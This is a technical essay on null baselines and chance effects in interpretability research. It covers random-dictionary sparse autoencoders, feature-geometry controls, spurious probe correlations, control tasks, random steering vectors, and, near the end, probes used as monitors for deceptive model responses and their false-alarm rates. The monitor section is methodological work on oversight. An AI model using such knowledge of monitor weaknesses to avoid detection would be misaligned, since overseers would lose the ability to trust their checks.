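No baseline matched the trained SAE on every metric. The soft-frozen SAE came close on interpretability, scoring 0.88, but only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7. Across all the models and SAE types tested with three random seeds, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing, and 20 of 30 for causal editing. With only three seeds per variant, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two variants perform equally well.

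The causal editing score averages success at changing the target fact with success at preserving the others. An edit that does nothing fails at the first and succeeds at the second, so it should score about 0.5. One frozen SAE on Llama confirms this. It explained none of the variance and classified at exactly chance level, but scored 0.485. In the Llama layer and the later Gemma layer, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.53, including the fully trained ones. The baselines tie with trained SAEs there because the test detected almost no effect from any of them. In layer 12 of Gemma, where trained SAEs reached 0.72, the frozen decoder's 0.55 is only slightly better than doing nothing.

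In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin found related problems in SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. Two of the measures in SAEBench failed so many checks that Chanin advises against using them, and the others were noisier and worse at separating good SAEs from bad ones than researchers had assumed. A small gap between a trained SAE and a random baseline may therefore be due as much to flaws in the test as to the SAE itself.

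### Why a random dictionary scores so well

Among 73,728 frozen random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the closest to any given feature has a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with it. But the SAE chooses 160 of these directions for each input, and their combination can approximate the input much more closely than any single direction can.

Take any activation vector h and select the 160 directions that point most nearly along it. A typical random cosine is 1/√2,304 = 0.021, and the best 160 out of 73,728 average about 3.1 times that, or 0.066. Now add the 160 directions together. Their components along h all have the same sign and add up to 160 × 0.066 = 10.5. Their other components point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, leaving a vector of length about √160 = 12.6. The cosine between the sum and h is therefore

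10.5 / √(10.5² + 12.6²) = 0.64,

and the share of h's squared length that the sum can reproduce, once scaled correctly, is 0.64², or 41%.

Korznikov and colleagues measured an explained variance of 40 to 46% with isotropic frozen decoders on Gemma. For Llama, with 4,096 dimensions and 131,072 latents, the same calculation gives 30%, and they measured 27 to 29%. The agreement may be partly luck, because real activations are not isotropic and a trained encoder doesn't select directions in exactly this way. But the only property of h that the calculation uses is its number of dimensions, so any vector, even noise, would give an explained variance of 40% with such a dictionary. Covariance-matched frozen directions did better, at 54 to 58% on Gemma.

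Sparse probing benefits from the number of latents in a different way, because it searches all of them for the best match to a set of labels. Let the average activation vectors with and without the labelled property be a distance Δ apart, and let |σ| be the typical distance of an activation from the mean. The closest of n random directions has a cosine of about √(2 ln n / d) with the line joining the two averages, and readings along it vary by about |σ|/√d if the variance is spread evenly. In standard deviations, the two groups' average readings then differ by

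√(2 ln n) × Δ/|σ|.

The number of dimensions cancels. With 73,728 directions, the first factor is 4.7. Even if Δ is only a fifth of |σ|, the groups are 0.95 standard deviations apart along the best random direction, and a threshold halfway between them classifies 68% of examples correctly. This applies most directly to the frozen encoder, whose latent directions are random. The property is present in the activations, and the search finds a direction that happens to capture some of it.

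The frozen decoder has a further advantage because its encoder is fully trained. Sparse probing uses only a latent's activations, which depend on the encoder. The frozen decoder's probing score of 0.69 is therefore weak evidence of how well random directions detect anything. It does show that good probing scores don't require good decoder directions, which researchers usually label and use for steering.

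### A direction that keeps 0.8 of its random start

The soft-frozen decoder came closest to the trained SAE overall, and Korznikov and colleagues treat its directions as nearly random. They calculate that an arbitrary feature has a less than 1 in 10³¹⁵ chance of lying within the permitted distance of any of the 73,728 starting directions. The calculation is correct, but it only rules out a latent that points exactly along the feature, and a latent can be useful without doing so.

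A direction w that has a cosine of 0.8 with its random start r can be written as

w = 0.8r + 0.6v,

where v is a direction perpendicular to r. The squares of 0.8 and 0.6 add up to 1, so w has length 1. Training can choose v freely. If v points along a feature, then w has a cosine of about 0.6 with that feature, which is 29 standard deviations from what chance would give in 2,304 dimensions. Several latents can also share the same v. In the average of ten of them, the learned parts reinforce one another while the random parts mostly cancel, and the result has a cosine of about 0.92 with the feature.

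Stricter limits on how far the decoder's directions can move show how much the learned part contributes. In the same layer, explained variance was 0.43 when isotropic directions were frozen and 0.69 with a minimum cosine of 0.95, which lets training choose only a tenth of each direction's squared length. Minimum cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 gave 0.73 and 0.79. Causal editing also rose, from 0.56 with frozen directions to 0.68 with a minimum cosine of 0.95. Sparse probing stayed between 0.64 and 0.67 throughout, so it is the only test here that is insensitive to the decoder's directions.

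The soft-frozen result is better read as a finding about training. Korznikov and colleagues observed that after 5% of its training, an ordinary JumpReLU SAE had an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, even though most of its directions had moved little from their random starting points. They suggest that SAEs get most of their reconstruction quality from small adjustments to a random dictionary. If so, a latent's direction may depend largely on its random starting point, even in a fully trained SAE that reconstructs well.

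*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* has narrowed its claim, as Heap and colleagues did theirs. An earlier abstract concluded that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The latest version concludes that current tests cannot confirm that SAEs do this, and presents the result as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs. It also recommends that anyone proposing a new SAE train all three baselines alongside it and report the gap on each test separately. Others have begun to adopt this kind of control. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies SAEs to numerical summaries of satellite data, includes 18 runs with frozen random decoders alongside its 90 ordinary ones.

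### Made-up concepts

A method can also be tested with concepts that nobody would expect a network to represent. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, had reported that the language model Gemma-2B arranges related concepts in a regular way. They whitened the output token vectors so that the vectors varied equally along every axis. After whitening, the direction for "animal" was perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "animal", and sets of categories such as mammals, birds and fish formed the corners of a simplex, the general form of a triangle or tetrahedron.

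In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues reran the analysis with five random categories of words, one of which began with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". These categories produced the same right angles and simplices, and so did animal categories when the token vectors were random.

The simplices follow from basic geometry. Any three points that are not on one line form a triangle, and any four that are not in one plane form a tetrahedron. Both shapes are simplices, and a handful of category vectors in 2,048 dimensions will practically always form one.

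*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* proves that whitening could make all the token vectors perpendicular if a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens. Suppose these vectors have length 1 and a category of T tokens is represented by the average of its vectors. Each token in the category has a dot product of 1/T with that average, so the average of any smaller group of those tokens does too. The category's average also has a dot product of 1/T with itself, so the difference between the two averages is perpendicular to the category's average. This right angle appears for every category and every subset of it, whatever the words mean. Gemma-2B has far more tokens than dimensions, so its whitened vectors cannot all be perpendicular, but they are approximately so, with chance cosines of about 1/√2,048 = 0.022.

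An earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, plotted words for joy against a direction for sadness and found them centred on zero, which seemed absurd for opposites. One of the criticised paper's authors replied in the comments that the critics had never estimated a direction for joy. The author estimated one from the critics' own word lists, and its cosine with the sadness direction was 0.22, ten times the typical chance value. The two directions are therefore not perpendicular, but their cosine is positive where most people would expect it to be negative.

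In the reply, the author also accepted that the original experiments lacked baselines and described new ones. Shuffling the vectors among the tokens left the right angles intact as long as the smaller category was a subset of the larger one, as the argument above predicts. The author then removed this overlap by estimating the two categories from separate sets of words. The right angles disappeared with the shuffled vectors but remained with the real ones.

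This last control is the informative one. If all the token vectors are perpendicular and the two categories share no words in the estimate, their averages have a dot product of zero, and the relevant cosine is −√(S/(S + T)) for groups of S and T words. With 50 words in the smaller group and 100 in the larger, it is −0.58, whereas a right angle would give 0. The real vectors can give a cosine near 0 only if words for mammals share a component with other words for animals. The critics were right that nonsense would have produced the same results as the original evidence, but the revised evidence supports a modest version of the claim, that related words have related vectors in a way that matches the hierarchy.

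When a reader repeated the simplex test with randomly drawn tokens, the random sets also formed simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories. This is expected, because the average of N unrelated vectors shrinks as 1/√N, while averaging preserves any component that all the words share. The distance from the centre can therefore help distinguish related words from random ones, even though both form simplices.

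### Whether two dictionaries agree more than chance

If an SAE finds features that belong to the network, a second SAE trained from a different random seed should find them too. A common measure of agreement takes each latent in one dictionary, finds the closest direction in the other, and averages the cosine similarities. Two random dictionaries score above zero on this measure, because the closest of many random directions almost always has a positive cosine similarity.

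Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, presented at ICML in 2026, derives the score for random dictionaries from the distribution of the largest of many random cosines. The prediction is within 0.03% of simulated values in 128 to 1,024 dimensions. In a small 128-dimensional network trained on modular arithmetic, the agreement between SAEs levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the random score. Random dictionaries of that size therefore score about 0.30, which could be mistaken for partial agreement without a calculated baseline.

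Reconstruction error stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, but agreement between the two dictionaries kept rising for over 1,000 passes. When the error levelled off, they agreed no better than random dictionaries. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* likewise reports that, with limited training, reconstruction can appear complete while decoder similarity is within 1.5% of chance. This fits Korznikov and colleagues' observation that SAEs achieve good reconstruction before their directions have moved far.

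Some training techniques can inflate measured agreement. Liu found that resetting latents that had stopped responding raised agreement to 0.888 by the tenth pass, but it then fell below that of SAEs trained without resets.

In one layer of Pythia-410M, long training brought agreement to 4.3 to 4.7 times the random score, regardless of the dictionary's size. However, the baseline uses isotropic directions, so it understates chance overlaps between directions learned from real activations. Uneven variance alone could produce a ratio of 4.5 only if the effective dimension were about 1,024/4.5², or 50. A covariance-matched baseline would show how much of the agreement comes from uneven variance.

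Even when SAEs agree on few latents, the unmatched ones may not be random. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated for each latent the probability that a similar one would appear in another SAE. Latents that reappeared carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text, but together they occupied much the same low-dimensional subspaces across SAEs. If a network uses a whole plane for some property, two SAEs can both represent that plane, but with one's axes rotated 45 degrees from the other's. Their latents would then have a cosine similarity of only 0.71.

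## When a probe or steering vector succeeds by chance

Researchers build probes and steering vectors from labelled examples, and a direction's readings can match those labels by chance. The size of this effect depends on how many examples there are and how many directions the researcher tries.

### Chance correlations with labels

Take a direction that has nothing to do with some property, and read it on n examples. Shift and scale the readings so that they average 0 and their squares average 1, and call them x₁ to xₙ. Let the labels y₁ to yₙ be +1 or −1, each decided by a coin toss. The correlation between readings and labels is then very nearly

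r = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ)/n.

The squared sum has n squared terms, which add up to n, and cross terms, which average to zero over the coin tosses. The variance of r is therefore n/n² = 1/n, and its standard deviation is 1/√n. With 100 examples, an unrelated direction typically has a correlation of about ±0.1 with the labels.

Uneven variance in the activations doesn't matter here, because the derivation assumes nothing about the readings, but it does assume that the labels are independent. With 50 tokens from each of 100 documents, the effective n is closer to 100 than to 5,000 if all tokens in a document share a label and have similar readings.

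The counting argument for overlaps also works for correlations, with n in place of d. The best of M roughly independent directions reaches a correlation of about √(2 ln M / n).

| Directions tried (M) | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (typical size) | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

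A correlation of 0.43 with balanced labels corresponds to an accuracy of about 68%. Someone who searches 10,000 neurons on 100 examples should expect to find one this accurate even if none is related to the labels.

Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, derive the distribution of the largest correlation that arises by chance. For M independent variables and n examples, n times the largest squared correlation is about 2 ln M − ln ln M, plus a random amount. With 10,000 variables and 100 examples, the largest correlation is typically about 0.40, and it exceeds 0.46 in one search in 20.

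Combining variables raises the chance correlation further. With n examples and M variables, n times the squared correlation for the best combination of s variables is roughly the sum of the s largest of M squared Gaussian numbers. With 1,000 examples and 10,000 variables, the best single variable has a correlation of about 0.13, and the best combination of ten reaches about 0.35.

Fan and colleagues illustrate the danger with measurements of gene activity in 90 people. A standard method chose 25 of 47,292 measurements to predict the activity of one gene, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with the true values. But if the measurements were independent, choosing 25 one at a time could remove about a fifth of the remaining variance at each step even when the target was pure noise, which would give a final correlation above 0.99.

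Real neurons are correlated, so testing 10,000 of them amounts to fewer than 10,000 independent tries. Fan and colleagues account for this by keeping the measured variables, replacing the target with random numbers, and repeating the search many times. A researcher searching for neurons can shuffle the labels and repeat the search in the same way. The best scores from the shuffled searches form the null distribution, which shows how high the best score tends to be by chance.

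### A probe can fit any labels

Fitting a linear probe amounts to searching every direction in the layer. Suppose the layer has d dimensions and the n training examples have linearly independent activation vectors h, so n is at most d. Requiring w · h to equal each example's label, +1 or −1, gives n linear equations in the d entries of w, which always have a solution. The resulting probe classifies every training example correctly, even if the labels were assigned at random.

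In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out what happens with more examples. His result applies to points in general position, which means that they have no accidental alignments, such as three points on one line in a plane. The number of ways to label n such points that one direction and a threshold can reproduce is

2 × [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, d)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For up to d + 1 points, this equals 2ⁿ, which is every possible labelling. For four points in a plane, it is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the two missing labellings are those that pair opposite corners.

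A linear probe can fit exactly half of all labellings of n = 2(d + 1) examples, and in a wide layer this fraction falls sharply around that point. For d = 4,096, the approximation in the lecture notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* implies that a probe can perfectly fit about 98% of labellings of 8,000 examples, half of those of 8,194, and about 1% of those of 8,400. So if someone labels 8,000 sentences by tossing a coin, a linear probe on this layer can almost certainly classify all of them correctly.

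Even when there are too many examples for a perfect fit, a least-squares probe explains, on average, a share d/n of the variance in random training labels, where d is the number of input dimensions and n is the number of examples. With d = 4,096 and n = 40,960, that share is 10%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.32 between the probe's predictions and the labels.

Accuracy on the training examples is therefore almost useless as evidence. On m new examples with coin-toss labels, the same probe would be right about half the time, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√m, or 5 percentage points for 100 examples. The size of the search that produced the probe doesn't affect this result, because the search didn't use the new labels. But if the researcher tests probes from 30 layers on those 100 examples and reports only the best, that probe would typically score about 60% by chance, assuming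 the layers' errors were independent.

### Control labels

A good score on new data shows that something in the activations predicts the labels, but not that it is the property the researcher had in mind. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They made control labels by randomly assigning each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, which it kept wherever it occurred. These labels carry no grammatical information, but a probe can still predict them in new sentences by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the control labels.

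| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. In the harder task of finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, a probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the control labels (93.0%) than on the real ones (92.3%).

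Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points versus 26.0). Accuracy may have been higher on the first layer only because probes can identify words more easily there.

The control works only because each random label is attached to something that recurs across examples. Barez and colleagues summarise the method as assigning random labels to inputs, but if every example got an independent random label, no probe could beat chance on new examples, and selectivity would just be accuracy minus chance.

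Later work criticised this design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task, so the best control probe simply memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe based on prompting the language model scored 74.48% on control tags, which made it the least selective probe tested, although other tests had suggested the opposite. Each random tag depends only on the word's identity, which the activations contain, so control accuracy measures both how much the probe can memorise and how easily it can identify the word. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead scores a probe by how compactly it lets someone describe the labels, which penalises memorisation without a separate control task.

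Selectivity remains useful when the control targets a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed the second control, so position alone cannot explain their scores. The average gain was about 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a ranking score where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

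### Dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many places in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some whose signal seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, revised November 2026) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. It defines a dead salmon as a case where a full analysis returns an explanation from a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Its examples cover most of the field's methods. Maps of the pixels that supposedly matter to an image classifier can look plausible even when the classifier's weights have been randomised. Probes recover properties from random embeddings, SAEs find explainable latents in random networks, and searches for circuits or high-level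 algorithms can succeed in them too.

The paper's demonstration uses 300 film-review sentences and a version of the language model BERT with random weights. Many principal components of the model's activations correlated with the sentences' sentiment at the usual 5% significance level. By the 1/√n rule, that requires a correlation of only 0.11, which one unrelated component in 20 should reach. Correcting for the number of tests would remove most of these correlations, but not the finding that a probe on the random network also beat guessing on held-out sentences.

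For this harder case, the paper proposes repeating the whole analysis on B networks with random weights. The p-value is

(1 + the number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1).

Twenty random networks are enough to reach 0.048. With 100 of them, the test gave different results for three probing tasks:

- **Sentiment in BERT.** Probes on every trained layer beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on random networks. The gap did grow in later layers.
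- **Parts of speech in BERT.** Only the middle layers beat the random networks.
- **The locations of places in Pythia-160M.** The random versions kept the trained token vectors, which alone predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the end of the network. The trained network's final layers did clearly better than that.

The analogy with the salmon is loose, because the fish was not processing the photographs, whereas a random network still passes on information about its input. Words such as "awful" change the activations of a random BERT, so a probe that detects them has found real information about the text. Comparison with random networks shows whether training added anything, but it doesn't show whether the information is present. The paper makes this point about parts of speech. Where the information came from may not matter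 to someone who only wants a working detector.

More broadly, the paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher states which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which explanations are candidates, and how to measure error, then reports the uncertainty. The paper regards noisy estimates as a lesser problem than non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off just one unit never changes the output, so A alone, B alone and both together all seem to explain it. But when the input is 0, setting either unit to 1 changes the output to 1. Each single-unit explanation fails to predict the effect of setting the other unit, so only the explanation that includes both fits.

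One objection is that better methods will solve these problems without a general statistical framework. The paper argues that many of the fixes so far, such as smaller probes and random baselines, are themselves statistical and that researchers introduced them case by case. Choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as others would, fails in the example because A alone and B alone are equally simple and both wrong. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. Its practical advice is easier to accept than its formalism, since several of the recommended baselines need at most one run of the network.

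### Three kinds of random steering vector

A steering vector can change a model's behaviour without acting through the intended concept. The usual control compares it with random vectors of the same length. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) examined how much this comparison can establish. They used a vector meant to make the language model Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, or less ready to agree with a user's mistakes. The vector is the average difference between activations for contrasting pairs of texts.

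Vectors of equal length can disturb a network by very different amounts, so Luo and colleagues scaled each vector until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount, a KL divergence of about 0.1. They then compared the real vector, which raised the behaviour score by 4.23, with 320 vectors from each of three families.

| Family | What it preserves | Standard deviation of cosine with the real vector | Effect that 5% exceed | Vectors that beat the real one |
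|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | None of the activations' structure | 0.014 | 2.35 | 0 |
| Random mixtures of the top eight principal components | The axes along which activations vary most | 0.34 | 3.84 | 0 |
| Sign-randomised | The same pairs and the same averaging, with each difference reversed or not by coin toss | 0.58 | 4.12 | 4 |

A random direction in an eight-dimensional space typically has a cosine of 1/√8 ≈ 0.35 with any vector in that space. The measured cosine is 0.34, so about nine-tenths of the real vector's squared length lies along eight principal components.

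The sign-randomised vectors look like the strictest control, because random signs should destroy the link with the labels. They do destroy it on average, but not in each vector. Let dᵢ be the difference for pair i, and let u be the direction of the real vector. With random signs, the components of the dᵢ along u mostly cancel, leaving about 1/√n of their typical size. The rest of each difference also cancels to about 1/√n of its size. Scaling the result back up enlarges both parts equally, so the cosine with u has a standard deviation of about

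A = (typical size of dᵢ · u) / (typical length of dᵢ),

where "typical" means the root mean square. The number of pairs drops out, so collecting more of them does not help. In the extreme case where all the differences are identical, A is 1 and every sign-randomised vector points exactly along u or exactly opposite to it. For the sycophancy vector, A is 0.61, close to the measured 0.58. Across 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, the standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

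All four sign-randomised vectors that beat the real one had a cosine similarity above 0.80 with it. They are near copies, so they do not show that an unrelated direction works as well. The p-value of 5/321, or 0.016, is still valid if, under the null hypothesis, each pair is equally likely to be reversed or not. It is above the threshold of 0.01 that Luo and colleagues had set in advance, but below the more common 0.05.

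The isotropic control has the opposite weakness, since it tests only directions almost perpendicular to the real one. Vectors with a cosine of about 0.3 produced 73% of the real vector's effect, so beating isotropic vectors is weak evidence that the chosen direction is special. The isotropic vectors also raised the score by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the real effect. Alignment cannot explain this average, because a vector and its opposite are equally likely to be drawn, so some of the effect seems to come from disturbing the network in any direction.

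One remedy is to use equal numbers of positive and negative signs, which exactly cancels any component that all the pairs share. Luo and colleagues balanced the signs this way within blocks of 16 pairs for vectors that make a model continue English text in French. Those vectors passed against all three families in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

Even a specific effect may not be the intended one. Luo and colleagues tested the sycophancy vectors on 64 facts, once with a user who was wrong and once with a user who was right, and scored the answers of two models in two ways. The vector raised the score in all four combinations of model and scoring method when the user was wrong, but lowered it in three of them when the user was right. It may have made the models more contrary rather than more truthful. A test with only mistaken users would have missed this.

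### Probes as monitors

A monitor applies a probe to everything a model reads or writes, and nearly all of that text is unrelated to the property of interest. Heimersheim has pointed out that, under superposition, the reading for a usually absent feature should be close to zero on most tokens, apart from interference, and large only on the few where the feature is present. But probes commonly give sizeable scores on most tokens. He suggests that a probe may combine several features, or that a feature such as deception may be active throughout the texts being scored. The second explanation does not easily account for similar scores on ordinary instructions.

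Fitting errors could also contribute. Suppose a probe is the difference between the average activations of two groups of 50 examples, and the true averages are |σ|/5 apart, where |σ| is again the typical distance of an activation from the mean. Each measured average has an error of about |σ|/√50, so their difference has an error of about |σ|/5. This error is about as long as the true difference, so the probe has a cosine of only about 0.71 with the true direction. The error also tends to be largest along the axes where activations vary most, so it adds to the score on almost any text. If a probe's scores on unrelated text vary no more than readings along covariance-matched random directions, interference and fitting errors are enough to explain those scores.

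High scores on irrelevant text, whatever their cause, matter most when the property is rare. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive and the probe detects 90% of those. In a million responses, it would then find 90 of the 100 deceptive ones.

| False-positive rate | False alarms per million responses | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 8% |
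| 0.01% | about 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 90% |

A probe can do well on common measures of quality and still raise many false alarms. A ranking score of 0.98 means that the probe ranks a random deceptive response above a random honest one 98% of the time. If the scores in both groups are Gaussian with the same spread, a threshold that catches 90% of deceptive responses also flags about 5% of honest ones, or over 50,000 per million honest responses.

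Checking more tokens raises the chance of a false alarm. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, and these chances are independent, a 500-token response has about a 5% chance of at least one. Showing that a false-positive rate is low also takes a lot of data. If a test on m honest responses produces no false alarms, the true rate per response could still be as high as about 3/m, at 95% confidence. Showing that this rate is below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 honest responses with no false alarms, and the responses have to resemble those the monitor will be used on.

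A monitor whose alarms are nearly all false can still be useful as a first filter. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it narrows a million responses to about 10,000 for a slower, more accurate check, and these include 90 of the 100 deceptive ones.

### Checking one reported cosine

Zeng and colleagues derived two steering vectors for happy versus sad in UniAR, a model that generates text and images. They derived one from 100 pairs of sentences and the other from 100 pairs of images. In the model's middle layers, the two vectors had a cosine of 0.47. These layers have 4,096 dimensions, so isotropic random directions have a typical cosine of 0.016, and 0.47 is 30 times that.

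**Centring the data** removes the part that raw activations in these layers share whatever they represent. Before centring, even a random text activation and a random image activation have an average cosine of 0.65. After centring, the average happy sentence and the average happy image have a cosine of −0.34, so their raw similarity would have been misleading. Centring does not change the 0.47, because the shared part has already cancelled in each steering vector.

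An isotropic null distribution is too lenient here, because both vectors come from activations and so favour the high-variance axes. A cosine of 0.47 would be only two standard deviations from zero if the effective dimension were about 18, but the other concepts make that unlikely. Zeng and colleagues built vectors for size, depth and left–right position in the same way, and the cosines between the text and image vectors were all within 0.03 of zero. The cosines for the remaining four concepts, age, cleanness, chaos and colour, were all positive, ranging from 0.14 to 0.60, whereas chance would produce negative values as often as positive ones. A more direct test would compare the text vector for one concept with the image vectors for the others.

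A high cosine is more likely to occur by chance when more directions are tried, and 0.47 is one of the highest values in a study covering eight concepts, three models and many layers. Among 1,000 independent comparisons of isotropic directions, the largest cosine would be about 0.06. With an effective dimension of 100, it would be about 0.37. The observed 0.47 exceeds both, but it exceeds the second by much less.

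Vectors from random halves of the UniAR pairs had cosines of at least 0.91 with each other, so the result doesn't depend on a few examples. However, both halves share the same sentence template and image-editing method, so pairs built another way would be a stronger test. In the models Emu3.5 and Liquid, the cosines between text and image emotion vectors were only 0.09 and 0.02. These models' image vectors were less stable, with agreement between halves as low as 0.45 for some concepts. But noise of that size would reduce a cosine by only about a fifth, so it cannot explain the difference from UniAR.

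Adding UniAR's text-derived emotion vector to image tokens shifted the images' emotion about as well as the image-derived vector did, and the image-derived vector worked about as well on text as the text-derived one. This test also needs a comparison with random vectors. For a different concept, camera height, the steering vector changed the model's preference between "above" and "below" by 4.50 nats, while eight random vectors of the same size changed it by an average of −0.17 ± 0.59 nats.

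The overlap of 0.47 is therefore very unlikely to be an accident, but the steering results do not show that a large overlap is necessary. In Emu3.5, the text-derived emotion vector steered images slightly better than the image-derived one, relative to each vector's usable range of strengths, although the cosine between them was only 0.09. This is possibly because Zeng and colleagues could apply transferred vectors at greater strength. Adding a vector with a cosine of 0.09 at five times the normal strength changes the reading along the other vector as much as adding one with a cosine of 0.45 at normal strength.
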